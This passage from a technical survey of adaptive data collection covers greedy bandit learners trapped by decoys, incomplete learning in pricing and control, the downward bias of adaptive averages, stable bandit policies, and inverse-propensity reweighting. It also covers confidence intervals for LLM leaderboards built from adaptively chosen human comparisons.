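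Suppose the list contains only two functions. The true one gives the two options mean rewards of $(0.6, 0.5)$, and its rival gives them $(0.4, 0.5)$. Rewards vary around their means with variance 1, and the learner starts with one trial of each option. The rival fits better whenever the first option's average reward is below 0.5, which happens after a single trial with probability $\Phi(-0.1)\approx0.46$. The learner then picks the second option. Both functions give that option the same mean reward, so more trials of it can't distinguish between them. A learner that starts with the true function can also get stuck if a later run of poor rewards pulls the first option's average below 0.5. In total, about 87 percent of learners end up stuck on the second option.

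Slivkins and colleagues call such a rival a decoy. If $f^*$ is the true function and $a^*$ its best option, then a function $f_{\text{dec}}$ with best option $a_{\text{dec}}$ is a decoy when

$$f_{\text{dec}}(a_{\text{dec}})=f^*(a_{\text{dec}})<f^*(a^*).$$

The decoy ranks an inferior option as best and correctly predicts that option's mean reward. A problem without decoys is self-identifiable, which means that for every inferior option, the list and the option's true mean reward are enough to conclude that it isn't the best.

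If the list stays the same but the truth is $(0.4, 0.5)$, a learner that wrongly believes $(0.6, 0.5)$ picks the first option, sees its average settle near 0.4, and drops the belief. The same algorithm with the same list can therefore fail or succeed depending on the truth. As in lending, underrating an option is the mistake that can last.

A known relationship between the options' rewards can remove the trap. Suppose the learner uses the fact that the two mean rewards add up to 1, and the true means are $(0.6, 0.4)$. If it keeps choosing the second option by mistake, that option's average settles near 0.4, which implies that the first is worth about 0.6, so the learner switches. Rewards from either option are equally informative. With the same noise as before, the learner picks the worse option about 50 times in total, losing 0.2 in expected reward each time, so its expected regret levels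 off at about 10.

A learner stuck on an inferior option cannot detect the mistake from its own data. Its predictions for that option are accurate and would pass a test on held-out records from the same period.

### Why decoys decide the outcome

Slivkins and colleagues prove that greedy learning has sublinear regret from any starting data if the problem is self-identifiable, and linear regret from some starting data if it is not. Their bounds use a gap, $\Gamma(f)$, which is the smallest nonzero difference between $f$ and any other function on the list at any single option. In the decoy example, the gap is 0.2.

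If the problem is self-identifiable and the learner starts with $T_0$ rounds of trial data, its expected regret after $t$ rounds is at most

$$T_0+\left(\frac{K}{\Gamma(f^*)}\right)^2 O(\log t).$$

In the proof, once the learner has picked an inferior option on the order of $K\log t/\Gamma(f^*)^2$ times, the option's average reward is almost certainly within half a gap of its true mean. Any function that assigns the option a different mean is off from that average by at least half a gap, and over so many trials this error makes it fit worse than the true function. The best-fitting function must therefore assign this option its true mean. Because the problem is self-identifiable, that function ranks some other option higher, so the learner stops picking the inferior one.

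For the case with a decoy, Slivkins and colleagues assume that the learner starts with exactly one trial of each option. They show that two accidents together are enough to trap it. First, the trials of all the other options happen to return rewards close to the decoy's predictions. Second, the average reward of the decoy's favourite option stays close to its true mean in every later round. The accidents involve different options, so they are independent, and each has a positive probability. If both happen, the decoy fits best at the start, the learner picks the decoy's favourite option, and the new rewards agree with the decoy. The learner then picks that option forever, with probability

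$$p_{\text{dec}}\;\ge\;e^{-O(K/\Gamma(f_{\text{dec}})^2)}.$$

This bound guarantees only that permanent failure is possible, and the guaranteed probability can be tiny. In the two-function example, $K/\Gamma^2$ is 50, so the guaranteed probability is about $e^{-50}$, or $2\times10^{-22}$, ignoring the constant hidden in the bound. The actual chance of being stuck from the start was 46 percent, so the bound is a poor estimate of the risk. More trial data can make the risk small. With 1,000 trials of the first option, the learner starts with the wrong function only 0.08 percent of the time. The expected regret is still linear, but a company running one such system might reasonably accept those odds.

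Self-identifiable problems are also easy for other methods. Slivkins and colleagues show that any algorithm has sublinear regret on them if it avoids options its data have already shown to be inferior. They find that most standard bandit problems without contexts are not self-identifiable, including nearly all those whose rewards are linear in an option's features.

For example, suppose a marketing email has two settings, each at $+1$ or $-1$, and the average payoff is 0.8 times the first setting plus 0.4 times the second. The best email uses $(+1,+1)$ and earns 1.2 on average. A learner that estimates the coefficients as 0.2 and $-0.2$ sends $(+1,-1)$, predicts a payoff of 0.4 and earns an average of $0.8-0.4=0.4$. Its formula has the correct form, but because its prediction matches the average payoff, it keeps sending the same email and never collects the data that would correct the coefficients.

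The full result applies only to finite lists, so these examples restrict coefficients and rewards to a grid of values. For infinite lists, Slivkins and colleagues have a version that leaves some borderline cases undecided.

### Prices that reveal nothing

Economists and control theorists studied this problem decades earlier. They call the greedy approach certainty equivalence, because it treats the current estimates as certain, and its failure incomplete learning. Taylor and Anderson (1976), in *Some Experimental Results on the Statistical Properties of Least Squares Estimates*, simulated a controller meant to hold an output at a target. The output is a linear function of the controller's setting, with two unknown coefficients, plus noise. After each round, the controller refits the line and picks the setting that would hit the target if the line were exact. The settings converged to the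 correct one, but the results did not confirm that the two coefficient estimates converged to their true values.

Tze Leung Lai and Herbert Robbins proved in 1982 that, for some coefficients, the settings have a positive probability of converging to a wrong value. Den Boer and Zwart (2014), in *Simultaneously Learning and Optimizing Using Controlled Variance Pricing*, extend the proof to a seller who refits a linear demand curve after each period and charges the price that looks best. They show that the price has a positive probability of staying at the highest allowed value forever. They concede that this probability may be very small and that a manager who saw the price stuck there would raise the limit. But their simulations suggest that the price can also settle at a wrong value inside the allowed range.

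Den Boer and Zwart also explain why wrong estimates do more harm in pricing than in control. Suppose true demand is $10-p$ at price $p$, but the seller estimates it as $12-1.5p$. Both formulas give 6 sales at a price of 4, so a seller who aims to sell 6 units would choose the right price despite the wrong estimate. A seller who aims to maximise revenue would also choose 4, and the 6 sales would match the estimate's prediction. But the best price is 5, which would earn 25 instead of 24.

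*Bayesian Dynamic Pricing Policies* (Harrison, Keskin and Zeevi, 2010) studies a simpler problem, motivated partly by consumer credit pricing. A seller quotes a price to each customer and observes only whether the customer buys. The chance of a sale at price $p$ is either $1.4-0.9p$ or $0.8-0.3p$, and the seller doesn't know which. The best price is 0.78 under the first curve and 1.33 under the second. At a price of 1, both curves give a 50 percent chance of a sale, so the seller learns nothing about which curve is right.

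If the seller gives the second curve a probability of $q$, the price with the highest expected revenue is

$$p=\frac{1.4-0.6q}{1.8-1.2q}.$$

At $q=2/3$, this price is exactly 1. The seller charges 1, learns nothing, still believes $q=2/3$ and charges 1 again. The seller permanently loses 8 percent of the best possible revenue if the first curve is true and 6 percent if the second is.

A seller can also reach this trap from other starting beliefs. Suppose it starts at $q=1/2$ and charges 0.92. Each sale lowers $q$ and each refusal raises it. As $q$ rises towards $2/3$, the price approaches 1 and the updates shrink, so $q$ never passes $2/3$. In the end, $q$ settles either at 0, where the seller knows that the first curve is true, or at $2/3$. Under the seller's initial beliefs, the expected value of $q$ stays at $1/2$ after any number of customers, so the probability of ending at $2/3$ is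 $3/4$. The seller is certain to get stuck if the second curve is true, because it can't end up sure of the first one, and it has a one-half chance of getting stuck if the first curve is true.

Incomplete learning can also occur without a price limit and with more than two possible curves. In *On Incomplete Learning and Certainty-Equivalence Control*, Keskin and Zeevi (2017) study responses of the form $y=\theta x+\text{noise}$, where $\theta$ is unknown and can be any number. In their main example, the true $\theta$ is 2.5, the noise has a standard deviation of 3, and the rule sets $x$ to the current estimate minus 1. An estimate of 1 gives $x=0$, so the response is pure noise. As the estimate approaches 1, each new observation carries less information, which makes it harder for the estimate to move away. In 20 percent of 2,000 simulated runs, the estimate settled at 1 and was still there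 after 30,000 rounds.

Keskin and Zeevi prove that the estimate in this linear model always converges to either the true value or the uninformative one, and that the second outcome has positive probability. They also show that learning is certain to succeed if the uninformative value can be ruled out in advance. For instance, if the decision-maker knew that $\theta$ was at least 1.5, $x$ would never fall below 0.5, and every response would be informative.

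### Variation that comes from outside

Greedy learners can also avoid getting stuck if circumstances keep changing their choices. *Learning to bid and bundle* (2026), which studies an agent for online retail, describes how this can happen when a seller has limited stock and repeated selling seasons. The best price changes with the remaining stock, and a slightly modified greedy policy can learn from the resulting variation. But the agent stops learning about clicks if a greedy plan sets its advertising bid to zero.

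In a contextual bandit, the variation can come from the cases themselves, so a learner that never explores deliberately may still try each option often enough to learn. Suppose option A always gives a reward of 0, and option B gives an average reward of $\theta x$, where $x$ is a feature of the case and the true $\theta$ is 1. If $x$ is always 1, a learner whose estimate of $\theta$ is $-0.5$ never picks B again. If $x$ is $-1$ for half of the cases, the learner picks B for those cases because it predicts a reward of 0.5. The actual reward averages $-1$, so its estimate of $\theta$ soon becomes positive.

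Slivkins and colleagues give conditions under which this always works for linear rewards. Each option's features must vary independently of the other options' features and in every direction that affects the reward. The cases the learner acts on then vary enough to determine every coefficient, whatever rule it follows. In theory, even very small variation suffices, but learning may then be slow. For features with random noise of standard deviation $\sigma$, earlier work gives a regret bound of order $\sqrt T/\sigma$ over $T$ rounds, ignoring logarithmic factors, so cutting $\sigma$ to a tenth makes the bound ten times larger.

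Variety doesn't help if one option has a constant feature that no other option shares. A learner that underrates this feature can avoid the option forever, as the greedy lender did with a group that shared no features with other applicants. Variety may also fail if the learner assumes only that similar cases have similar rewards. Slivkins and colleagues show that decoys are common under this assumption, because results from the chosen options don't determine the rewards of options very different from them.

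The experimental evidence is also mixed. Slivkins and colleagues cite a large 2021 comparison of contextual bandit algorithms by Alberto Bietti, Alekh Agarwal and John Langford, in which greedy methods performed well in some settings but exploration was needed in others.

### Randomness from fitting the model

The theorem about decoys assumes that the learner finds the best-fitting function exactly. Training in practice is less exact, and the resulting noise can change which option looks best. Li, de Queiroz Casanova and colleagues (2025), in *RIE-Greedy*, argue that this noise can replace much of the deliberate exploration. They study boosted trees, which build a predictor by adding small decision trees one at a time. Early stopping ends the process when more trees no longer reduce the error on a randomly chosen validation set.

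With two options and no other features, the first tree predicts the same reward for both, and the second tree separates them. The learner keeps the second tree only if the same option does better in both the training and validation halves of the data. Otherwise the model treats the options as equal, and the learner picks one at random. Li and colleagues show that, with enough data, the chance of rejecting the second tree is approximately the two-sided p-value of a test for a difference between the options.

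Suppose each option has 100 trials, with success rates of 60 and 50 percent. The difference of 10 percentage points has a standard error of 7 points, which gives a p-value of about 0.15. The learner therefore treats the options as equal about 15 percent of the time and picks the apparently worse one about 8 percent of the time. This is close to Thompson sampling, an exploration method that picks each option with the probability that it is the best, given the data. The result holds only if the learner uses a fresh random split at each refit and chooses at random when the model treats the options as equal.

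Li and colleagues' analysis covers only the case of two options without other features. They tested more complex cases in simulations based on about 200,000 marketing emails, with rewards generated by a model fitted to the real outcomes. The results depended on the setting:

| Simulated setting | Result |
|---|---|
| 18 offers and two customer features | Early stopping greatly improved greedy learning, but carefully tuned exploration methods did better |
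| 50 offers and 113 customer features, stable preferences | All methods performed similarly, including greedy learning without early stopping |
| The same offers and features, changing preferences | Early stopping adapted faster, and extra exploration added little or nothing |

Li and colleagues attribute greedy learning's good results in the stable setting with many features to the variety of customers. Early stopping can't explain these results, since greedy learning did about as well without it. The researchers also warn that it is hard to check in practice whether a set of cases is varied enough, and that this source of exploration may fail when preferences change.

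The changing setting gives better evidence for early stopping, but that evidence comes from one simulated shift in one company's data. Every simulation also began with 1,000 randomly chosen offers, or about 20 trials of each of the 50 offers in the larger settings. Even the learners that did not deliberately explore therefore started with data that no greedy policy had selected.

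## How adaptive collection biases averages and confidence intervals

A learner that explores enough can avoid getting stuck, but ordinary statistical methods can still give misleading results on the data it collects. For example, a hospital might run an adaptive trial that gives more patients the treatments that seem to work. It then wants to estimate how well each treatment works, including those given to few patients. Under most adaptive policies, the average outcome observed for each treatment will be too low in expectation.

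### Why averages come out too low

Nie, Tian and colleagues (2018), in *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias*, prove this for policies that meet two conditions. The first, which they call Exploit, is that raising an option's average, with all else equal, never makes the policy stop picking it. The second is that when the policy passes over an option, that option's results don't affect which of the others it picks. Under these conditions, the expected value of each option's average after a fixed number of rounds is at most its true mean. They are equal only if the number of times the policy picks the option doesn't depend on that option's results.

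Greedy learning and epsilon-greedy both meet the two conditions. Epsilon-greedy picks an option at random a small share of the time and is greedy otherwise. Nie and colleagues also cover Thompson sampling and an upper confidence bound (UCB) method, which adds an allowance for uncertainty to each option's average and picks the option with the highest total.

The cause is the same asymmetry as in lending. An option that does well early by luck gets picked more often, and the extra data pulls its average back down, while one that does badly early by luck gets picked less often, so its average can stay too low.

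Two fair coins are enough to show the effect. A learner flips each coin once, counting heads as 1 and tails as 0, then flips the coin with the higher result again. If they tie, it flips coin A. The third flip is worth 0.5 on average, which gives four equally likely cases:

| First flips (A, B) | Third flip | A's expected average | B's expected average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads, heads | A | 0.75 | 1 |
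| Heads, tails | A | 0.75 | 0 |
| Tails, heads | B | 0 | 0.75 |
| Tails, tails | A | 0.25 | 0 |

Each of the last two columns averages 0.4375, so both coins have a bias of −0.0625. If the coins land heads with probabilities $\mu_A$ and $\mu_B$, the biases are

$$-\tfrac12\,\mu_A(1-\mu_A)\,\mu_B \qquad\text{and}\qquad -\tfrac12\,\mu_B(1-\mu_B)(1-\mu_A).$$

The better option can have the larger bias. If A lands heads with probability 0.9 and B with probability 0.8, A's average is biased downward by 0.036 and B's by 0.008. B usually lands heads, so whether A gets another flip depends mostly on A's own first result.

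The flips themselves are fair. In the example with two fair coins, the learner flips A 1.75 times on average and gets 0.875 heads, which is exactly half. The bias appears only when it divides the heads by the number of flips in each run, because that number depends on the results. Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2019), in *Are sample means in multi-armed bandits positively or negatively biased?*, express the bias of an option's average $\hat\mu$ after $N$ picks as

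$$\mathbb{E}[\hat\mu]-\mu=-\frac{\text{Cov}(\hat\mu,N)}{\mathbb{E}[N]}.$$

The bias is negative when better averages go with more picks. The theorem about low averages applies only when the option and the stopping time are fixed in advance, so the bias can also be positive. For example, if someone flips a fair coin until the first head, the share of heads will be 0.69 on average rather than 0.5, because an early head ends the flipping before later tails can lower the share. Reporting only the option with the best results also pushes the estimate up.

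Nie and colleagues tested how often several averages are too low at once by simulating five options with different means over 100 rounds, 10,000 times for each policy. At least three of the five averages were below their true means in 66 percent of greedy runs, 74 percent of UCB runs, 59 percent of epsilon-greedy runs and 67 percent of Thompson sampling runs. If the errors were independent and equally likely to be high or low, this would happen in 50 percent of runs.

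More rounds don't always remove the bias. In one set of simulations, the UCB method's bias for the best option soon approached zero because it kept picking that option. The greedy learner's bias for the best option levelled off below zero because, in some runs, it stopped choosing that option after poor early results. Estimates for inferior options could stay biased under both methods.

### Two ways to correct the averages

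One way to remove this bias is to draw two results each time the policy picks an option. The first result guides later choices, and the second goes into a held-out set used only for estimation. The held-out averages are unbiased, but they use only half of the data.

Nie and colleagues instead propose a conditional maximum likelihood estimator, which finds the means that make the observed results most probable given the sequence of options the policy picked. In the coin example, a third flip of B reveals that A's first flip was tails and B's was heads. Once the estimator accounts for that choice, the first two flips add no information, and only the third provides information about B. To preserve more information, the method adds random noise to the policy's choices so that they no longer fully reveal the earlier results.

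They tested both repairs in small experiments with 8 to 40 draws:

| Measure | Held-out set | Conditional maximum likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| Bias remaining | None in expectation | 2 to 18 percent of the original |
| Mean squared error | 101 to 135 percent of the original | 40 to 99 percent of the original |

Weighting each result by the inverse of its propensity also removes the bias, but under epsilon-greedy it raised the mean squared error to between 2.4 and 4 times the original.

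The conditional method's advantage was largest after 1,000 rounds of greedy learning with two options, where it cut the mean squared error to 0.4 percent of the original. Much of this gain probably comes from the added noise rather than the estimator. With true means of 1 and 0.75, the added noise would split the picks about 56 to 44, whereas an ordinary greedy learner can abandon one option almost immediately. Both repairs change how the learner collects data, so they can't correct an existing dataset.

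### Regression errors that do not follow a bell curve

Regression has a similar problem. A linear regression models each outcome as a weighted sum of features plus a random error, and least squares picks the weights that minimise the sum of squared differences between predicted and actual outcomes. An adaptive policy uses the history to choose each case's features before the new error occurs, so the error still averages zero given that history.

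This is enough for the estimates to converge if information grows in every direction. Deshpande, Mackey and colleagues (2017), in *Accurate Inference in Adaptive Linear Models*, restate a theorem that Tze Leung Lai and Ching Zong Wei proved in 1982. With $p$ weights and error variance $\sigma^2$, the squared distance between the estimated and true weights is at most

$$C\,\sigma^2 p\,\frac{\log\lambda_{\max}}{\lambda_{\min}},$$

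where $C$ is a constant, and $\lambda_{\max}$ and $\lambda_{\min}$ measure the information in the most and least explored directions. In a bandit problem without other features, these are the numbers of times the learner has picked its most and least used options. After a million picks of one option and 1,000 of another, the fraction is 0.014. If the learner never picks the second option again, the fraction starts to grow, and the theorem no longer guarantees convergence.

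An estimate that converges to the truth can still have an unreliable confidence interval. The usual 95 percent interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate, and it contains the truth 95 percent of the time if the error, measured in standard errors, follows a bell curve. Adaptive collection can change the shape of that curve, so the interval may contain the truth more or less often than 95 percent of the time.

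Suppose a learner gives an option a short trial and drops it if its average falls below a cutoff, which happens to lie two standard errors below the true mean. Otherwise, the learner collects so much more data on the option that the trial hardly affects its final average. The learner drops the option in 2.3 percent of runs, and the 95 percent confidence interval misses the true mean in all of them. In the other 97.7 percent, the interval misses 5 percent of the time, which adds 4.9 percentage points. The overall miss rate is therefore about 7.2 percent instead of 5.

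Deshpande and colleagues looked for such errors by simulating a trial with 1,000 patients and two equally good treatments 5,000 times under each of three policies. The least-squares errors clearly did not follow a bell curve, and the usual intervals contained the true value less often than they should. Intervals built to hold under any policy contained it nearly every time but were much wider. Their own correction, which reduces bias but adds variance, brought coverage closer to the intended level, with wider intervals than ordinary least squares.

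Zhang, Janson and Murphy (2020), in *Inference for Batched Bandits*, study policies that update only after a large batch of results and always give each option some minimum probability. They show that, with two options, the errors in the averages approach a bell curve if one option is better, but not if the two are equally good. When one is better, larger batches make the policy almost certain to favour it, so the share of picks each option gets is predictable. When they are tied, chance in the first batch decides which one the policy favours in the second, however large the batches are.

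Real options are rarely exactly tied, but a small difference can have almost the same effect as a tie. If two options differ by 0.02, rewards have a standard deviation of 1, and each option gets 100 trials, the worse one will have the higher average 44 percent of the time. Zhang and colleagues found in simulations that the usual confidence intervals missed the true value too often when the difference was small compared with the noise.

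One remedy is to estimate the difference between the options separately in each batch, divide each estimate's error by its standard error, and then combine the batches. The probability of picking each option is fixed within a batch, so each batch's scaled error follows something close to a bell curve, even if the probabilities vary unpredictably between batches. In simulations where the options had equal average rewards, this method kept false positives near the intended rate even in small samples. With 500 or more observations, a weighted estimator did too, and it was slightly better at detecting real differences, provided average rewards did not change over time.

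### Policies with predictable counts

A different approach is to choose a policy that leaves ordinary intervals valid. A policy is stable if the number of times it picks each option becomes predictable. Formally, if $N_{a,T}$ is the number of times it picks option $a$ in $T$ rounds, there must be a non-random number $N^*_{a,T}$ that grows without limit and satisfies

$$\frac{N_{a,T}}{N^*_{a,T}}\to 1 \quad\text{in probability.}$$

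Lai and Wei's theorem then implies that the usual intervals have the right coverage in the long run.

Khamaru and Zhang (2024), in *Inference with the Upper Confidence Bound Algorithm*, prove that a standard UCB rule is stable, even when options are tied. The rule picks the option with the largest value of

$$\hat\mu_a+\sqrt{\frac{2\log T}{n_a}},$$

where $\hat\mu_a$ is the option's average so far and $n_a$ is the number of times the rule has picked it. If one of two equally good options gets ahead by luck, its allowance shrinks with each pick, and the other option soon catches up. In 5,000 simulated runs with two tied options, Khamaru and Zhang found that the errors were close to a bell curve under UCB but not under epsilon-greedy.

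Stability can take a long time to appear. By a rough calculation, when two options are tied and the reward variance is 1, each option's count typically differs from $T/2$ by a fraction $1/\sqrt{\log T}$ of $T/2$, which is 33 percent after 10,000 rounds and still 27 percent after a million. The guarantee also assumes that the rule updates after every result. Zhang and colleagues show that when UCB updates only between large batches and the options are tied, its errors also don't follow a bell curve.

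Rules with lower worst-case regret can be unstable. With $K$ options, the worst-case regret of standard UCB is of order $\sqrt{KT\log T}$. A variant called MOSS removes the logarithm by cutting an option's allowance to zero once it has been chosen $T/K$ times, but this also removes most of what keeps the counts even. Praharaj and Khamaru (2025), in *On Instability of Minimax Optimal Optimism-Based Bandit Algorithms*, prove that MOSS and eight related rules are unstable when all options are identical. In their simulations, the usual intervals missed too often under all of these rules. The conflict between low regret and stability may not be fundamental, since *Stabilizing Bandits using Regularization* (2026) describes a different kind of policy that is stable and has nearly optimal regret.

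Thompson sampling has the same weakness when options are tied, and *Stable Thompson Sampling* (2025) corrects it by widening the distributions the policy samples from. *Optimism Stabilizes Thompson Sampling for Adaptive Inference* (Yan and Zhong, 2026) extends this correction to any fixed number of tied options. It also analyses a version that adds an allowance to each average, with $\beta$ setting the allowance's size. Over $T$ rounds, this version picks an option that is worse than the best by $\Delta$ about $2\beta\log T/\Delta^2$ times. For a difference of 0.1 and a million rounds, doubling $\beta$ from 1 to 2 raises the number of these picks from about 2,800 to 5,500 and the resulting regret from about 280 to 550. The proof requires $\beta$ to grow with $T$, but it can grow arbitrarily slowly.

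Stability helps more when a regression has many features. According to *Avoiding the Price of Adaptivity* (2025), intervals that must hold for any adaptive policy have to be wider by a factor of order $\sqrt{d\log T}$, where $d$ is the number of features and $T$ is the number of rounds. A stable policy avoids this widening. For 10 features and 10,000 rounds, the factor is nearly 10, ignoring constants.

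### Ranking language models from human comparisons

These problems now affect rankings of language models. On platforms such as Arena, people choose the better of two models' answers to the same prompt. Because human judgments are expensive, platforms often use earlier results to decide which models to compare next. Even so, Sargent, Sun and colleagues (2026) report in *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* that in October 2026 the top model on Arena's mathematics leaderboard could plausibly rank anywhere from 1 to 29.

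Rankings of this kind often use the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each language model a single score and assumes that the chance of $i$ beating $j$ is

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\beta_i-\beta_j)}},$$

where $\beta_i$ and $\beta_j$ are their scores. If this formula is wrong, the scores depend on which pairs the platform compares. Suppose A beats B 60 percent of the time, B beats C 60 percent of the time, and A and C are evenly matched. No set of scores fits all three facts. If the platform compares every pair equally often, the best-fitting scores imply that A beats C 57 percent of the time. If it almost never compares A with C, they imply 69 percent.

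Sargent and colleagues tested the effect on a dataset with about 64,000 prompts, answers from ten language models, and ratings of those answers by other language models. The dataset has no human comparisons, so they simulated people's preferences with a separate scoring model. In each of 1,000 trials, a policy chose 10,000 comparisons. The greedy policy chose a random pair of models 10 percent of the time and otherwise chose two of the five models with the highest current scores. After a brief initial phase, it compared each pair from the current top five about 40 times as often as any other pair.

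The researchers calculated 90 percent intervals for the score differences between all 45 pairs of models. The table shows the lowest coverage among the 45 pairs. PPI++, an earlier method, combines human comparisons with judges' ratings but doesn't correct for unequal propensities. PP-Rank, the researchers' own method, also uses both sources but weights each human comparison by the inverse of its propensity.

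| Policy, apart from 10 percent random choices | Human data, unweighted | Human data, weighted | PPI++ | PP-Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy: compares the current top five | 0.40 | 0.88 | 0.00 | 0.88 |
| Favours pairs with similar scores | 0.50 | 0.87 | 0.00 | 0.88 |
| Arena's 2024 rule | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| Variant of Arena's 2025 rule, favouring high scorers | 0.72 | 0.88 | 0.17 | 0.88 |

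The weighted results are close to the intended 0.90. Even if every interval had a true coverage of exactly 0.90, the lowest of 45 measurements, each from 1,000 trials, could easily be about 0.88 by chance.

Sargent and colleagues attribute the unweighted failures to unequal comparison frequencies combined with a model that doesn't fit. The results for Arena's 2024 rule support this explanation. That rule also adapts to earlier results, but it compares all pairs about equally often, and the unweighted intervals work almost as well as the weighted ones. The low coverage in the other rows therefore mainly indicates that the estimates are approaching the wrong values, rather than anything about the shape of their errors. The judges' ratings probably made PPI++ worse by narrowing its intervals around those wrong values.

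Adaptive collection also made it easier to identify the best model. A separate test, with 200 trials for each method, measured how often the data were enough to do this with confidence. Weighted human data alone were enough in 38 percent of trials when the policy chose pairs at random, and in 52 percent when it concentrated on models that might still be the best. PP-Rank raised this to 74 percent under the same adaptive policy. Because the preferences were simulated, these results show how the statistical methods behave, but not how accurately they would rank models by real people's preferences.

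Even with judges' ratings, a platform can't stop comparing some pairs altogether. Sargent and colleagues prove that if people's preferences are noisy and a pair's propensity falls to zero over time, no well-behaved estimator of that pair's win rate can have errors that shrink at the usual rate of $1/\sqrt T$. Good judges do let a platform make fewer of the expensive comparisons. In a simulation with four models, PP-Rank matched the precision of weighted human data while cutting costs by 53 percent with a perfect judge, but by only 14 percent with a judge whose predictions were an equal mix of perfect and uninformative ones.

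## Reweighting data by how likely each observation was to be collected

In the language-model rankings, confidence intervals worked once each comparison was weighted by the inverse of its propensity. The same weighting can correct the average loss on a training set, the errors of a recommender system or a city's crime records. It works under any policy whose propensities are known and above zero, although small propensities make the results noisy.

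### How the weights recover the right average

Suppose a lender wants to measure its model's average loss over two groups of 1,000 applicants each. The loss is 0.1 for everyone in the first group and 0.4 for everyone in the second, so the true average is 0.25. The lender records every outcome in the first group but each outcome in the second with probability only 0.1, so it can expect 1,000 records from the first group and 100 from the second. With those counts, the unweighted average loss is $(1000\times0.1+100\times0.4)/1100\approx0.127$, about half the true average.

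Inverse-propensity weighting divides each recorded loss by the probability of recording it. For $n$ cases, let $e_i$ be the propensity of case $i$, and let $o_i$ be 1 if its outcome is on record and 0 if not. The estimate is

$$\hat R_{\text{IPW}}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{o_i}{e_i}\,\text{loss}_i .$$

Each record from the second group now has a weight of 10, because it stands for itself and nine missing cases. The estimate becomes $(1000\times0.1+100\times0.4\times10)/2000=0.25$. Each case contributes its loss divided by $e_i$ with probability $e_i$, and nothing otherwise, so its expected contribution equals its loss. Under adaptive collection, $e_i$ depends on the history, but the same argument holds in every round. The formula also divides by $n$, which is fixed. Dividing by the number of records caused the bias in adaptive averages.

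Suppose the lender records outcomes in the second group with probability 0.01. It can expect ten records, each with a weight of 100. Five records would give an estimate of 0.15, and fifteen would give 0.35. The estimate is still right on average, but its standard deviation rises from 0.019 to 0.063. Dividing by the sum of the weights instead of $n$ often helps, though it adds a small bias. It would change those two estimates to 0.20 and 0.28.

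If the probability of collecting a record from the second group is 0, the weighted estimate is 0.05 whatever that group's loss is, because there are no records to weight. Dividing by the sum of the weights gives 0.1, which is the first group's loss. Reweighting therefore requires positivity, meaning that every group has a nonzero probability of being collected.

### Training on weighted losses

A learner can also minimise the weighted average when it fits a model. In the earlier example, the true relation was $y=x^2$ and the learner fitted straight lines. Suppose the target inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 2, but the policy takes 90 percent of its inputs from the lower half of that range. With plenty of data, the unweighted line predicts 2.8 at $x=2$. Weighting the lower half by $0.5/0.9$ and the upper half by $0.5/0.1$ gives the best line for the target, which predicts 3.3. The true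 value is 4, and some error remains after weighting because no straight line can match the curve across the whole range.

Bibaut and colleagues prove that this works on data from a contextual bandit, even though the policy changes with the history. Suppose the smallest propensity in round $t$ is of order $t^{-\beta}$, with $\beta$ between 0 and 1. If the family of rules isn't too complex, the weighted learner's excess loss over the best rule in the family shrinks at least as fast as

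$$T^{-(1-\beta)/2}.$$

With constant exploration, $\beta=0$, and halving this bound takes four times as much data. It takes eight times as much if $\beta=1/3$ and about a million times as much if $\beta=0.9$. At $\beta=1$ the bound no longer shrinks. *Policy Learning with Adaptively Collected Data* had earlier given only a rate of $T^{-(1/2-\beta)}$ for learning which action to take, and that bound does not shrink with more data once $\beta$ reaches one half. Bibaut and colleagues' rate matches the best possible one in a closely related setting.

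They tested the method on 51 classification datasets, which they turned into bandit problems. On each, an epsilon-greedy policy ran for 100,000 rounds, exploring in round $t$ with probability $t^{-1/3}$, which fell to about 2 percent by the end. They then fitted models to the collected data and measured the errors on new rounds with randomly chosen actions. Weighting clearly reduced the error of linear models but made little difference for decision trees, which are flexible enough to fit the outcomes fairly well wherever the policy collected them.

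### Doubly robust estimates and steadier weights

Predictions can reduce the noise from large weights. A doubly robust estimate starts with a predicted outcome $\hat m_i$ for every case and uses the weighted records only to correct the prediction errors:

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[\hat m_i+\frac{o_i}{e_i}\,(y_i-\hat m_i)\right].$$

In the lending example, $y_i$ is the loss on case $i$. Suppose the recording probability in the second group is 0.01 and the lender predicts a loss of 0.35 there instead of the true 0.4. The correction from each record is now based on an error of only 0.05, so the standard deviation falls from 0.063 to 0.008. A poor prediction leaves the estimate unbiased but can make it noisier. For example, predicting a loss of 1 would raise the standard deviation to 0.094. The method is called doubly robust because it also works if the propensities are wrong but the predictions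 are right on average for each kind of case. In an adaptive experiment, each prediction must use only earlier data.

An unbiased estimate can still have misleading confidence intervals. Hadad, Hirshberg and colleagues (2019), in *Confidence Intervals for Policy Evaluation in Adaptive Experiments*, describe a trial with two equally good options. The experimenter assigns them equally in the first half, then gives the apparently better one to 90 percent of people in the second. If an option does well early, its second-half records have a weight of 1.1. If it does badly, their weight is 10, and the final estimate has nearly four times the variance. Across repeated trials, the errors come from a mix of these two cases, so they don't follow a bell curve, however long each trial is.

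Hadad and colleagues therefore give each round a second weight. In the simplest version, they multiply the bracketed term for round $t$ by $\sqrt{e_t}$, then divide the total by the sum of these multipliers. This makes a record's overall weight proportional to $1/\sqrt{e_t}$, so the weights of 1.1 and 10 become about 1.05 and 3.2. Every round adds about the same variance to the total, whichever option did well early. As the data grow, the estimate's small bias disappears and the usual confidence intervals become valid. These results require propensities that fall no faster than $t^{-\alpha}$ for some $\alpha$ below 1. A policy that meets this condition explores more than the policies with the lowest regret, but its regret can still be sublinear.

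In simulations with three options and up to 100,000 rounds, confidence intervals from the variance-stabilising weights had roughly the right coverage, even for a poor option that the policy had picked only about 50 times. The doubly robust estimate without these weights was unbiased but had large errors. The plain average often had the smallest errors, especially when the options differed a lot, but its usual intervals were unreliable when the differences between options were small. *Off-Policy Evaluation via Adaptive Weighting with Data from Contextual Bandits* (2021) extends the approach to problems where each case has its own features.

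Square-root weights are less suitable for training. Bibaut and colleagues tried them, and the full weights did better for linear models. This is probably because square-root weights only partly undo the policy's choice of cases, so a regression model of the wrong form fits the wrong mixture of cases. Changing the balance between rounds does no harm in Hadad and colleagues' trial, because every round estimates the same average.

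### Choosing which cases to label

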